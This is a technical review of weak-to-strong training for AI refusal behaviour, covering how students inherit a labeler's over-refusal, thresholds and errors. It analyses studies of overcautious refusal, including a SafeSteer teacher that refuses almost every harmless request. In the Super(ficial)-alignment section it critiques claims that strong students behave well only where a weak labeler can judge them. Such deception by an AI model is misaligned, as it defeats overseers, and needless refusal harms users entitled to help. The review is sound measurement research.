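A model is on the frontier across these models if no other model dominates it. In the full OR-Bench results, only Mistral-7B (0.04% over-refusal, 13.79% harmful compliance) and Qwen-2.5-32B (0.17% over-refusal, no observed harmful compliance) are on the frontier. A line between these two points does not show a trade-off available to either model, because moving from one point to the other means switching to a model that was trained differently. At 0.17% over-refusal, Mistral's fitted curve puts its harmful compliance at about 6% or 7%, not zero.

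Plotting a labeler and several students as one dot each wouldn't show what trade-offs any of them could make at other thresholds. A frontier drawn through the best dots would mix differences in the models' discrimination with differences in the thresholds their training produced.

### How much of a difference is chance

Each point on a curve comes from a limited set of requests, so experimenters need an interval for the difference between two models. They can get one by resampling requests, a method known as the bootstrap:

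1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original requests, with replacement, keeping harmful and harmless requests separate.
2. Keep every model's responses to a drawn request together.
3. Find the threshold that gives each model the chosen over-refusal rate on this new set.
4. Record the difference in harmful compliance.
5. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

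Keeping the responses together matters because the models share the same easy and hard requests. Chang and colleagues used 10,000 such resamples to compare models with and without their system, though at fixed operating points. Related requests, such as paraphrases of one prompt, should also stay together because they provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

Finding the threshold again in each resample accounts for uncertainty that a simple interval leaves out. Suppose experimenters test the labeler on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. If they treat its over-refusal rate as exactly 20%, the 95% margin of error on its harmful compliance is about 3 percentage points. Allowing for error in the over-refusal rate nearly doubles the margin, to about 6 points. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the smaller set of harmless requests.

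Resampling requests doesn't capture how much results vary between training runs. Zbib and colleagues repeated the training of their selected models with three random seeds. Between runs, the standard deviation was 0.13 to 0.57 points for over-refusal and 0.41 to 1.10 points for refusal of harmful prompts. That was enough for Fanar to reach the 90% target in two runs and miss it in the third. The variation can be far larger in other setups. In a different kind of training, two runs of Llama-3-8B ended with 29.5% and 74.8% over-refusal, although they differed only in the order of the data file and in chance.

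A weak-to-strong study should repeat the whole process, including training the labeler. Repeating only the student's training would measure how much students vary under one labeler, which might be unusually cautious.

**Thresholds chosen on separate data.** Experimenters who choose the threshold that scores best on the test set partly select for luck. Jain and colleagues raised their F1 score from 0.935 to 0.946 with category thresholds, but they chose those thresholds on the same requests they used for testing. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard that decides whether an AI agent should act, ask a person or refuse. The researchers first swept a threshold on the test data, then checked for this problem by repeating the evaluation with a threshold chosen on other data. The new threshold was slightly lower and gave the agent a little more autonomy, but the main conclusions held.

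A threshold chosen on one set won't produce exactly the intended rate on another. Chang and colleagues set their refusal threshold so that no more than about 5% of harmless prompts should exceed it, but their calibration set had only 75 harmless prompts, so the third-highest harmless score determined the threshold. For one model the threshold was 0.70, and the probe scored about 9% of the harmless test prompts at or above it. A study that aims for 20% over-refusal should report both that target and the rate it obtained on the test set.

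Good models give so few harmful responses that ordinary test sets can't distinguish them. Al Hasan and Biswas report a harmful compliance rate of 0.30% ± 0.42 points for Llama-3-8B. The width of that interval implies about 650 harmful requests, so the rate reflects roughly two harmful answers. Qwen-2.5-7B's 0.16% reflects one, and a difference that small doesn't show which model is safer. For models with no harmful answers, the published interval of 0.00 ± 0.00 is too narrow, because finding none in 650 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

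This means that comparing a student and a labeler that are both fairly safe takes many requests. If a model gives 4 harmful answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, its measured rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. Measuring a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmful requests. If the labeler complies with 2% of harmful requests and the student with 1%, experimenters need about 2,300 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the two models' errors are unrelated. If the labeler also makes every error the student makes, about 800 requests given to both models are enough. These numbers assume that the judge grades every answer correctly. If it wrongly flags even 1% of safe answers, a model with a true rate of 1% will have about as many false cases as real ones.

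## Testing whether the student copied the labeler

A student can match its labeler's error rates while making different mistakes. Student C and its labeler both refuse 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Suppose each refuses 200 of the same 1,000 harmless requests. If C learned the labeler's confusions, the two sets of 200 should mostly overlap. If they barely overlap, C has different weaknesses that happen to produce the same number of errors, and correcting the labeler's mistakes might not help it much.

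### Measuring shared errors

Wrongful refusals and missed harms need separate counts:

$$\text{repeated refusals} = \frac{\text{harmless requests that both models refuse}}{\text{harmless requests that the labeler refuses}}$$

$$\text{repeated misses} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that both models answer harmfully}}{\text{harmful requests that the labeler answers harmfully}}$$

A student might learn from its labeler to refuse anything that mentions killing, but still catch most of the harmful requests that the labeler misses. A figure that pools both kinds of error would not show this difference.

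Some overlap is due to chance. C refuses 20% of harmless requests, so even if its errors had nothing to do with the labeler's, it would refuse about 40 of the labeler's 200. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe an existing measure called error consistency that corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

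The observed value is the share of requests on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected value is the share expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If C and the labeler share 120 wrongful refusals, they match on 84% of the harmless requests, against an expected 68%, so *k* is 0.16/0.32, or 0.50.

Chance is too low a baseline, though, because models share mistakes even when neither learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and slightly more often if they came from the same company.

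The ceiling model provides a better baseline. It never sees the labeler's labels, so its overlap with the labeler mostly reflects requests that are hard for both. At its usual threshold it refuses only 50 of the 1,000 harmless requests, so it can't repeat more than a quarter of the labeler's 200 mistakes. Experimenters should first lower its threshold until it also refuses 200. The results might then look like this:

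| Model with 200 wrongful refusals | Shared with the labeler | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 40 | 0 |
| Ceiling model, threshold lowered | 90 | 0.31 |
| Student C | 120 | 0.50 |
| Exact copy | 200 | 1 |

C shares 80 more errors with the labeler than chance predicts, but only 30 more than the ceiling model does. Those 30 are the best estimate of how many errors C learned from the labels.

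Matching the thresholds also matters for student A. Suppose A ranks requests exactly as the labeler does but has a lower refusal threshold. It then repeats all 200 of the labeler's wrongful refusals but only half of the labeler's missed harms, because it refuses the other half. Error consistency is 0.65 on harmless requests and 0.62 on harmful ones, which looks like partial copying. Raising A's threshold to match the labeler's would bring both values to 1.

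Measuring these two fractions takes more data than measuring error rates, because only the labeler's mistakes count toward them. C repeats 60% of the labeler's wrongful refusals, and with 1,000 harmless requests the margin of error on that figure is about 7 percentage points. With the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, the labeler would make only 50 wrongful refusals, and the margin would be about 14 points, nearly as large as the 15-point difference between C and the ceiling model.

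Mistakes in the gold labels also inflate the overlap. If 20 of the 1,000 "harmless" requests are actually harmful, both models will probably refuse most of them, and each request they both refuse counts as a shared error. The ceiling model will also refuse most of them, so comparing C's overlap to the ceiling model's removes much of this bias.

Gold labels are still essential, because a student that disagrees with its labeler may be correcting it or making a new mistake. Li and Cai give an example in their linear setting where two truths are consistent with the same predictions from the labelers and their students, so no amount of unlabeled data could distinguish them. Under one truth, a student's squared error is 3 lower than its labeler's, and under the other it is 1 higher.

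### What earlier studies of agreement found

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured student–labeler agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models gave the same answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy. Agreement could not have exceeded that accuracy if the students had matched the labeler only where it was right, so they must have repeated some of its mistakes.

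Larger students repeated fewer of the labeler's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Adding a training term that rewards confident predictions further reduced agreement with the labeler, mainly on questions the labeler got wrong. Burns and colleagues separated questions by whether the labeler was right, but not by the kind of mistake, so their results can't show whether a student copies false alarms more readily than misses.

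They also tested whether the pattern of errors matters. They took correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy, either at random or by a rule, such as choosing the longest prompts. Although every set of labels was equally accurate, the students' results varied widely. Students quickly overfitted to an easy rule like prompt length, but often learned the right answers despite random errors.

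In an extreme version, the team added the weak model's label to each prompt, so that a student could copy it without learning anything else. The average fraction of the performance gap that students recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models are with CAPA, which extends error consistency by using each model's probabilities. If one model gives refusal a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, a count of final choices treats them as opposites, while CAPA treats them as nearly the same. Across 12 model pairs and 15 datasets, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from weak labels on tasks where the student and its weak labeler differed more.

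They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar errors. If that holds for refusals, the overlap between the labeler and the ceiling model will grow as both improve, and researchers who compare overlap only with chance will increasingly mistake shared difficulty for copying.

### Inheriting a threshold without the confusions

A student can learn to rank requests well from a labeler's judgments and still inherit a bad threshold. The simplest case is a labeler whose errors depend only on whether a request is truly harmful. Let *f* be the share of harmless requests that it labels harmful (false alarms) and *m* the share of harmful requests that it labels harmless (misses). Some requests are ambiguous, so let *p* be the true probability that a given request is harmful. The probability *q* that the labeler calls it harmful is

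$$q = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-f-m)\,p$$

With enough data, a student can learn *q*. It will then match the most labels if it refuses whenever *q* is above ½, which means whenever

$$p > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this cutoff in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). It applies when *f* and *m* add up to less than 1.

For example, if the labeler has 30% false alarms and 5% misses, the cutoff is 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31. This student refuses requests that have more than a 31% chance of being harmful, while a student trained on correct labels would refuse only those above 50%. If it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as student B does, and trained on equal numbers of each, it will refuse about 94.5% of harmful requests and 17% of harmless ones, compared with B's 90% and 10%. It refuses far fewer harmless requests than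 its labeler, which refuses 30% of them, but it has still inherited some of the labeler's caution.

The size of the shift depends on the balance between the two kinds of error. The labeler in the running example has a 20% rate of each, so the cutoff stays at 0.50. If a labeler wrongly refuses more than half of harmless requests, *q* is always above ½, and the student learns to refuse everything.

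The labeler's errors don't change the student's ranking, because *q* rises whenever *p* does. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves that, with errors of this kind, any scoring function that maximizes the area under the ROC curve on the corrupted labels also maximizes it on correct ones. Sweeping the student's threshold against gold labels would therefore show its good frontier even if its default threshold is poor.

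Experimenters can correct the threshold by making the student refuse when *q* exceeds (1 + *f* − *m*)/2, which is 0.625 in the example. If they don't know *f* and *m*, they can use the share of training requests that the labeler called harmful as the threshold. Menon and colleagues show that this threshold, which requires no gold labels, minimizes the average of the two error rates. It is also 0.625 in the example because half of the requests are harmful.

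All of this assumes that the student gives its most likely response. If it instead samples from the probabilities it learned, it will refuse about 30% of even plainly harmless requests, as the labeler does. A study should therefore use the same sampling settings for every model and, ideally, measure the refusal probability directly.

### When errors follow alarming words

The ranking may not survive if the labeler's errors depend on superficial features of a request. Suppose alarming words such as "kill" appear in half of the harmful requests and a fifth of the harmless ones. The labeler has the usual overall error rates of 20%, but its errors depend heavily on wording:

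| Wording | False alarms | Misses | Student's cutoff for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80% | 5% | Below 0, so it always refuses |
| Plain | 5% | 35% | 0.75 |

If each request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, the student refuses every harmful request and the 200 of 1,000 harmless requests that contain alarming words. Its over-refusal rate is 20%, the same as the labeler's, and it repeats 160 of the labeler's 200 wrongful refusals. Its other 40 wrongful refusals are on requests the labeler got right, because the student applies the labeler's rule more consistently than the labeler did.

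No single threshold corrects this. The student assigns a *q* of 0.80 to a question about killing a Python process, but only 0.65 to a plainly worded harmful request. A threshold high enough to allow the Python question would also allow every plainly worded harmful request. Experimenters should therefore count errors separately for alarmingly and plainly worded prompts, ideally using matched pairs like those in XSTest.

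*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives conditions under which the ranking stays the same even though error rates vary between requests. Roughly, the labeler must make more errors on requests near the borderline than on clear ones. This fits a labeler that struggles with ambiguity, but not one that mislabels an obviously harmless question because it contains the word "kill".

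Their results also show that a student can have the opposite problem, a good threshold but a bad ranking. Suppose the labeler flips 40% of labels on medical requests and 10% on others, whether or not the request is harmful. The student's cutoff stays at 0.50 in both groups. But a medical request with an 80% chance of being harmful gets a *q* of 0.56, while another request with a 60% chance gets 0.58. The student correctly treats both as harmful at its default threshold, but sweeping the threshold upward would clear the medical request first, even though it is more likely to be harmful.

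*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, as a remedy for labels biased by misleading features. This doesn't require anyone to identify the misleading feature, but it could make things worse in the example with alarming words. The student would be at least 90% confident only about alarming requests that are harmful and plain ones that are harmless. In that subset the wording predicts harm perfectly, so retraining would reinforce the mistaken rule.

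### A model of partial inheritance

Du and colleagues' theory also predicts how a labeler changes a student's discrimination (*K*) and its lean toward refusal. For each type of request, they turn the labeler's behavior into a push on the student's log odds of answering:

$$B = 2\,\text{artanh}\big[(\text{labeler's answer rate} - \text{labeler's refusal rate}) \times \tanh\gamma\big]$$

The coupling γ is how strongly training aligns the student's responses with the labeler's. The student's new values are

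$$K_{\text{after}} = K_{\text{before}} + B_{\text{ordinary}} - B_{\text{hazardous}}$$

$$\text{lean}_{\text{after}} = \text{lean}_{\text{before}} - (B_{\text{ordinary}} + B_{\text{hazardous}})$$

For example, a student with a *K* of 3 and no lean answers about 82% of ordinary requests and refuses about 82% of hazardous ones. Its labeler answers 80% of ordinary requests and refuses 95% of hazardous ones, which gives it a *K* of 4.33 and a lean of 1.56. With a coupling of 0.5, the push is 0.569 on ordinary requests and −0.885 on hazardous ones.

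| | K | Lean | Answers ordinary | Refuses hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 3.00 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| Labeler | 4.33 | 1.56 | 80% | 95% |
| Student after training | 4.45 | 0.32 | 89% | 92% |

The student is slightly better than its labeler at telling hazardous requests from ordinary ones, and it adopts only about a fifth of the labeler's bias toward refusing. It refuses fewer ordinary requests than the labeler, but also fewer hazardous ones.

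This is a theoretical prediction. Du and colleagues checked *K* on refusal-token data that didn't involve a student learning from a labeler. They also developed the theory for small students trained by larger models. Experimenters can't set the coupling directly, so they would have to estimate it from one labeler and student, then check whether that estimate predicts the results with other labelers.

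The theory is also doubtful at high coupling because its equations combine the two models' judgments as if they were independent evidence. As γ grows, the student takes on the labeler's entire lean, but its *K* approaches 7.33, the sum of the two models' values. Under this assumption, any labeler that answers ordinary requests more often than hazardous ones improves the student's discrimination, however poor its labels are. The theory therefore can't describe a strong student that gets worse by learning a weak labeler's confusions.

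### Controls

Experimenters can't tell from a single student which explanation is right, because several could account for the same error rates. They need comparisons that change one thing at a time.

**Labelers with different thresholds.** Experimenters can set one labeler's refusal threshold at several levels and train a separate student on each set of labels. The labeler's ranking of requests stays the same, so any systematic change in the students' caution comes from the labeler's threshold. The table shows what the label-noise formula predicts for students with B's discrimination if half of the training requests are harmful. Each pair gives the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests.

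| Labeler | Student that inherits the threshold | Student that keeps its own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 66% / 10% | 82% / 5% | 90% / 10% |
| 80% / 20% | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| 90% / 34% | 95% / 18% | 90% / 10% |

A student that copies the labeler completely would match the labeler's rates in every row. These predictions are approximate, because a real labeler's errors don't depend only on whether the request is harmful. If we trained only on the middle labeler's labels, we couldn't tell whether the student had copied the labeler, because both kinds of student would refuse 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones.

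**Random errors at the same rates.** Another student should train on gold labels after 20% of the labels on harmful examples and 20% of those on harmless examples are flipped at random. These labels contain as many errors of each kind as the labeler's, but the errors have no pattern to learn. If this student does much better than the one trained on the labeler's judgments, the pattern of the labeler's errors is causing the worse performance. If both do equally badly, the number of errors or the amount of data is the more likely cause. The rates of false alarms and misses must each match the labeler's, not just the overall accuracy, because a different balance between them would also move the threshold.

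Many strong models have already had safety training, so a student may refuse some of the same harmless requests as its labeler before it is trained on any labels. Experimenters should measure the student's initial error rates and how much its errors overlap with the labeler's, then attribute only the change to the new labels. Using a pretrained model without safety training reduces this problem, but the model may have no stable refusal behavior to measure. In that case, a few examples in the prompt can provide a rough baseline.

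**Hard and soft labels.** A hard label is the labeler's final choice, and a soft label is the probability it assigns to the request being harmful. Suppose the labeler gives a request a 40% chance of being harmful. The hard label is "harmful" with a threshold of 0.3 and "harmless" with a threshold of 0.5, but the soft label is 0.4 either way. If moving the labeler's threshold affects only the student trained on hard labels, that student inherited the threshold. Soft labels can still pass on caution if the labeler's probabilities are too high.

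The ceiling model provides the baseline for overlap and shows where the strong model's threshold ends up when it is trained on correct labels.

All students should have the same training length and regularization (methods that limit how closely a model fits its training data). *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists both among the existing explanations for how students avoid their labelers' errors. It argues that training must be constrained tightly enough to keep the student from learning those errors, but loosely enough for it to learn the right concept. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping when the student scored best against gold labels raised the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end.

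With these controls, each outcome should leave a different pattern:

| Outcome | Frontier | Errors shared with the labeler at matched rates | If the labeler becomes more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Same as the labeler's | Well above the ceiling model's | Student becomes equally cautious |
| Shift | Same as the labeler's | Well above the ceiling model's | Student's threshold still differs from the labeler's |
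| Improve, own threshold | Better | Close to the ceiling model's | Little change |
| Improve, inherited threshold | Better | Close to the ceiling model's | Student becomes more cautious |
| Same totals, different errors | About the same | Close to the ceiling model's | Depends on whether it inherits the threshold |

Real students will often fall between these rows. For example, a student might have a better frontier overall but still repeat the labeler's false alarms about weapons. Applying the table to each topic separately would reveal this.

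### Does calibration carry over?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's calibration error can't differ from its labeler's by more than an amount that depends on their disagreement:

$$|\text{student's error} - \text{labeler's error}| \leq 2\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

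Here *d* is the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical. The bound is loose for students that differ even slightly from their labelers. In their experiments, the smallest Pythia model had an expected calibration error of 0.049. If a student's divergence from it were only 0.01, the bound would still allow the student's error to be anywhere from 0 to about 0.15. (For two-way choices, the error in the formula is twice the expected calibration error.)

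Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the less harmful of two answers, using 4,000 examples labeled by a weaker model. As the students trained for longer, their accuracy and calibration error both fell toward the labeler's values. Calibration improved because the smallest models were the best calibrated to begin with. The largest GPT-2 model eventually became less accurate than the smallest, which had supplied its labels.

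This is good evidence that longer training can make a student more like its labeler, but it doesn't show that the student inherits the labeler's caution. The models compared two answers and never decided whether to refuse a request. Calibration error also ignores direction, so a model that overestimates harm can have the same score as one that underestimates it. A study of refusals should report the average predicted probability of harm minus the actual share of harmful requests. This difference is positive for an overcautious model.

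### A teacher that refused almost everything

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, report a striking case in which students didn't adopt their teacher's over-refusal. They made each teacher by steering a chat model's internal activity toward refusal, then trained an unsteered copy of the same model to imitate it. The teachers refused even the question of who Larry Page is. The team tested the models on 805 harmless instructions:

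| Model | Refusals before training | Teacher's refusals | Student's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 98.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 96.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 1.2% |

The teacher rates come from a language model judge, and the other rates come from a search for refusal phrases. That difference in method is far too small to explain the gap between teachers and students. The students also became safer on average across seven safety benchmarks, with the rate of harmful responses falling from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B, though only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B.

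However, SafeSteer's teacher is the student's own starting model with an added push toward refusal. Because the teacher isn't a weaker model, the experiment doesn't test whether a strong student can overcome a weak labeler's confusions.

The students also had little opportunity to learn over-refusal. Li and colleagues trained them on only 100 prompts, all harmful, so the teacher's refusals were correct. They also limited the training signal to 50 tokens (words or word fragments) associated with refusal. When they removed that limit in a separate test, they reported the effect on math and coding but not on over-refusal, so the results don't show how much the limit protected the students from learning to over-refuse.

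A closer test would add harmless prompts to the training data and have the teacher label those too. The teacher wrongly refuses far more than half of harmless requests, so the label-noise formula predicts that a student trained on its final choices would refuse everything. If the student still answered harmless requests, that would be much stronger evidence that a student can avoid learning its teacher's excessive caution.

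## What weak-to-strong studies report

In most published weak-to-strong studies of safety, strong students score somewhat better than their labelers. None of the studies discussed here reports both over-refusal and harmful compliance for the same student, so none can show whether the student copied, shifted or improved its labeler's trade-off. They do answer parts of the question, such as how well safety gains carry over to new data and how those gains change when the student also learns to be helpful.

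### Recognizing unsafe prompts

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, had models classify prompts as safe or unsafe, a task close to deciding whether to refuse. GPT-2 small labeled the training data for GPT-2 medium. The data contained 6,421 unsafe prompts and 5,047 safe ones. They came from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and S-Eval, which had too few safe prompts, so the team used ChatGPT to write more.

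The safety score is plain accuracy:

| | Labeler | Student | Ceiling model | Student's gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 72.5% | 75.0% | 86.3% | 2.5 points | 0.181 |
| Several labelers, combined by vote | 73.1% | 75.4% | 86.3% | 2.3 points | 0.174 |

For the second row, the team trained several labelers on different random samples of the data and combined their predictions. The student's accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but its PGR fell because the labelers' accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Choosing between the two methods by PGR would therefore select the one with the less accurate student.

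Ye and colleagues didn't split accuracy by type of error, so a change of threshold could explain the student's whole gain. Suppose 56% of the test prompts are unsafe, as in the full dataset. A labeler that flags 60% of unsafe prompts and about 12% of safe ones would be 72.5% accurate. If its suspicion scores for safe and unsafe prompts are each normally distributed, it could reach 75% just by lowering its threshold until it flagged 68% of unsafe prompts and 17% of safe ones. This labeler couldn't exceed about 77% at any threshold, so the ceiling model must have a better frontier than such a labeler, but it's unclear whether the student does.

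The safe prompts also make the test easier than it should be. The team asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful" prompts, which probably don't resemble the borderline requests in XSTest. A model might separate the safe prompts from the unsafe ones partly by writing style. High accuracy on such data wouldn't show that a model can tell a question about killing a Python process from one about killing a person.

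Ye and colleagues also describe an unsafe prompt that both the labeler and the student failed to flag. The student could have copied the labeler's error, but one example isn't enough to rule out that the prompt was hard for both.

A second experiment measured the toxicity of text that the models wrote. The average toxicity score was 0.259 for the labeler, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. The reported PGR is 0.373, but the paper's formula gives 0.037/0.059, or about 0.63. The published figure seems to be the share of the gap that the student did not close. The student therefore did better than reported, but the experiment did not measure the quality of its text beyond toxicity.

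### Choosing between two responses

Much of the other evidence comes from preference data, where a model picks the better of two responses. Le and colleagues trained reward models on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. They used two pairs of models. In one, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters labeled data for a Llama model with 8 billion. In the other, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters labeled data for a Qwen model with 8 billion. Each smaller model learned from gold labels on half of each training set, then labeled the other half for the larger one.

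They tested each student on held-out data from its own dataset and on the two other datasets about the same goal. Their accuracy figures give these average gains over the labeler, in percentage points, for students with ordinary fine-tuning on the labeler's judgments:

| | Own dataset | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| Harmlessness, Llama | +3.0 | +1.9 |
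| Harmlessness, Qwen | +0.6 | +1.5 |

Le and colleagues stress that success on familiar data can hide failure elsewhere. For example, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where guessing would score 50%. Its labeler's accuracy fell about as much, from 74.0% to 53.0%. The students' accuracy often transferred badly, but they usually still beat their labelers. Across all 24 tests on unseen datasets, the ordinary students beat their labelers in 22, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the other.

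Some larger failures came from methods meant to improve on ordinary fine-tuning. With SEAM, which uses rationales from the strong model, a Qwen student trained on the harmlessness dataset RAIL scored 10.8 points below its labeler on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

Le and colleagues also separated the drop in score caused by weak labels from the drop caused by changing datasets. On an unseen dataset, the ordinary student scored on average 6.4 points below a strong model trained on that dataset's own gold labels. The gap was 5.2 points for a strong model trained on gold labels from the student's original dataset, so the weak labels account for only about 1.2 points. The team's own method, ANCHOR, which keeps the student's internal activity close to that of the pretrained model, reduced the part due to weak labels to 0.2 points.

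If refusals follow the same pattern, a student's needless refusals of unfamiliar requests may come more from narrow training data than from its labeler's mistakes. Researchers who tested the student only on unfamiliar requests, without a ceiling model, could wrongly attribute all of these refusals to the labeler.

On their own datasets, five of the 12 ordinary students scored higher than the ceiling model, which is the strong model trained on gold labels. Four of those five were harmlessness models. One possible reason is that the students learned from the labeler's probabilities, which can reduce overfitting, while the gold labels recorded only which response won. The differences are small and may also be due to chance. The small gap between the ceiling and labeler scores produced the extreme PGR values described earlier.

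A reward model only ranks responses, so its pairwise accuracy doesn't measure a refusal threshold. The model can still lean toward cautious responses, and this may raise its accuracy on harmlessness data. In the three harmlessness datasets, the preferred response was the longer one only 34% to 43% of the time, compared with 56% to 59% in the helpfulness datasets. A model that always chose the shorter response could therefore be right on up to 66% of RAIL's pairs, but on no more than 44% of the pairs in any helpfulness dataset.

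Le and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the models' internal activity doesn't separate refusal behavior from verbosity. They also tested each model only on the goal it was trained for. Testing the harmlessness models on helpfulness data, as Bai and colleagues did, would help show whether those models had mainly learned to prefer short, cautious replies.

### When the student also learns to be helpful

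Yang and colleagues, in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied what happens to a student's harmlessness when it has a second goal. Their labelers and students ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, with extra tests on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In each experiment, the labeler learned from 4,000 harmlessness comparisons with gold labels and then labeled another 4,000. The team trained three students:

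- The first learned only from the labeler's harmlessness labels.
- The second also learned from 4,000 helpfulness comparisons with gold labels.
- The third had an artificial second goal. Whenever it preferred the more harmful response, training pushed it further in that direction.

The *conflict tax* is the harmlessness performance that a student gives up for its second goal. To measure it, the team counted the test questions that the first student got right and a student with a second goal got wrong. The *deception score* is the share of these lost answers that the strong model knew and the labeler didn't:

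$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{lost answers known to the strong model but not to the labeler}}{\text{all lost answers}}$$

An answer counts as "known" to a model if the model gives it a probability of at least 75% after training on gold labels. If a student loses 200 answers because of the second goal, and 80 of them are known to the strong model but not to the labeler, the score is 80/200, or 0.40.

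When the team trained reward models, all scores were around 0.2 or higher. Some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the labeler. Scores rose with a more capable student or a less capable labeler. The same pattern appeared when the team changed the 75% cutoff to 70%, 80% or 85%, and when it trained the students to write preferred responses instead of scoring them.

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as evidence of deception, meaning that the student behaves well where its labeler can judge it and misbehaves where the labeler can't. But random losses would also give a positive score. If 30% of the first student's right answers were to questions that only the strong model could answer, losses spread evenly over all its right answers would give a score of 0.30. That share is probably largest when the labeler is the smallest GPT-2, which can answer the fewest questions,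 and the highest scores appeared with that labeler. Two students trained in the same way would also disagree on some questions by chance, and the team ran each experiment only once.

Yang and colleagues compared the scores with the share of test questions known only to the strong model. When GPT-2 XL was the labeler, the scores grew faster than this share as the strong model became more capable, especially with the artificial second goal. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

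Weak training signals could explain the same growth. Suppose the labeler gives the right response a probability of 55% on one question and 90% on another, and the student learns those probabilities. A second goal has to shift the student's log odds by only 0.2 to flip the first answer, but by 2.2 to flip the second. Answers the labeler was unsure about are the easiest to lose. A stronger student also gets more of those questions right before the second goal is added, so it has more right answers to lose. The team's comparison used the share among all test questions, which doesn't account for this.

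In another test, the team trained students only on correct labels that the labeler was confident about. This didn't lower the deception scores, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. However, the filter also removed the examples that the labeler was unsure about, so the student had no direct harmlessness training on such questions to counteract the second goal.

Scores fell when the labeler first trained a mid-sized model, which then labeled data for the strong one. Both explanations predict this, because the mid-sized model can correctly answer some questions that the original labeler can't and can give clearer labels for them.

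Yang and colleagues face a similar ambiguity when they compare students trained only on weak harmlessness labels with strong models trained on gold labels. Many of the students' extra errors were on questions that the strong model could answer correctly but the weak model could not. They say they can't fully separate deception from the effect of wrong labels on those questions.

All of these results seem more likely to come from an ordinary trade-off combined with weak or wrong labels than from deception. The student could produce them without keeping track of what its labeler knows. To test this, researchers could move some of the labeler's confident labels toward 50% and retrain the student. If the new losses appeared where the labels had been weakened, signal strength would explain them better than deception would.

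Even without deception, a student's harmlessness gains beyond its labeler's knowledge can disappear when it also learns to be helpful, and the labeler is poorly equipped to detect the loss. Developers should therefore measure safety again after helpfulness training, using gold labels that don't depend on the labeler.

Yang and colleagues did not measure the trade-off itself. They tested only harmlessness, so the size of any gain in helpfulness is unknown. They also used gold labels for helpfulness, and left to future work the case where one labeler supplies both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In that case, the student could inherit the labeler's balance between the two goals.

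### Changing the labeler's priorities

Training several labelers with different priorities is a more direct way to find out what a student inherits. Pawelczyk and colleagues did this for fairness, robustness and privacy. They added a term of adjustable strength to the labeler's training to favor one of these properties. They trained students on labels from an ordinary labeler and from one trained with the extra term, then added the term to the student's training too.

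The table shows whether each property improved from the labeler to the student and again from the student to the ceiling model:

| Property | Ordinary training | Extra term for the labeler only | Extra term for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to unfamiliar writing styles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to adversarial changes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

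A student with a "no" can still have inherited something from its labeler. When only the labeler was trained with the fairness term, the student became fairer than an ordinarily trained student, but not fairer than its labeler. The robustness term raised the labeler's accuracy on adversarially altered text from 71% to 78%. The student's accuracy rose too, but it no longer beat the labeler's.

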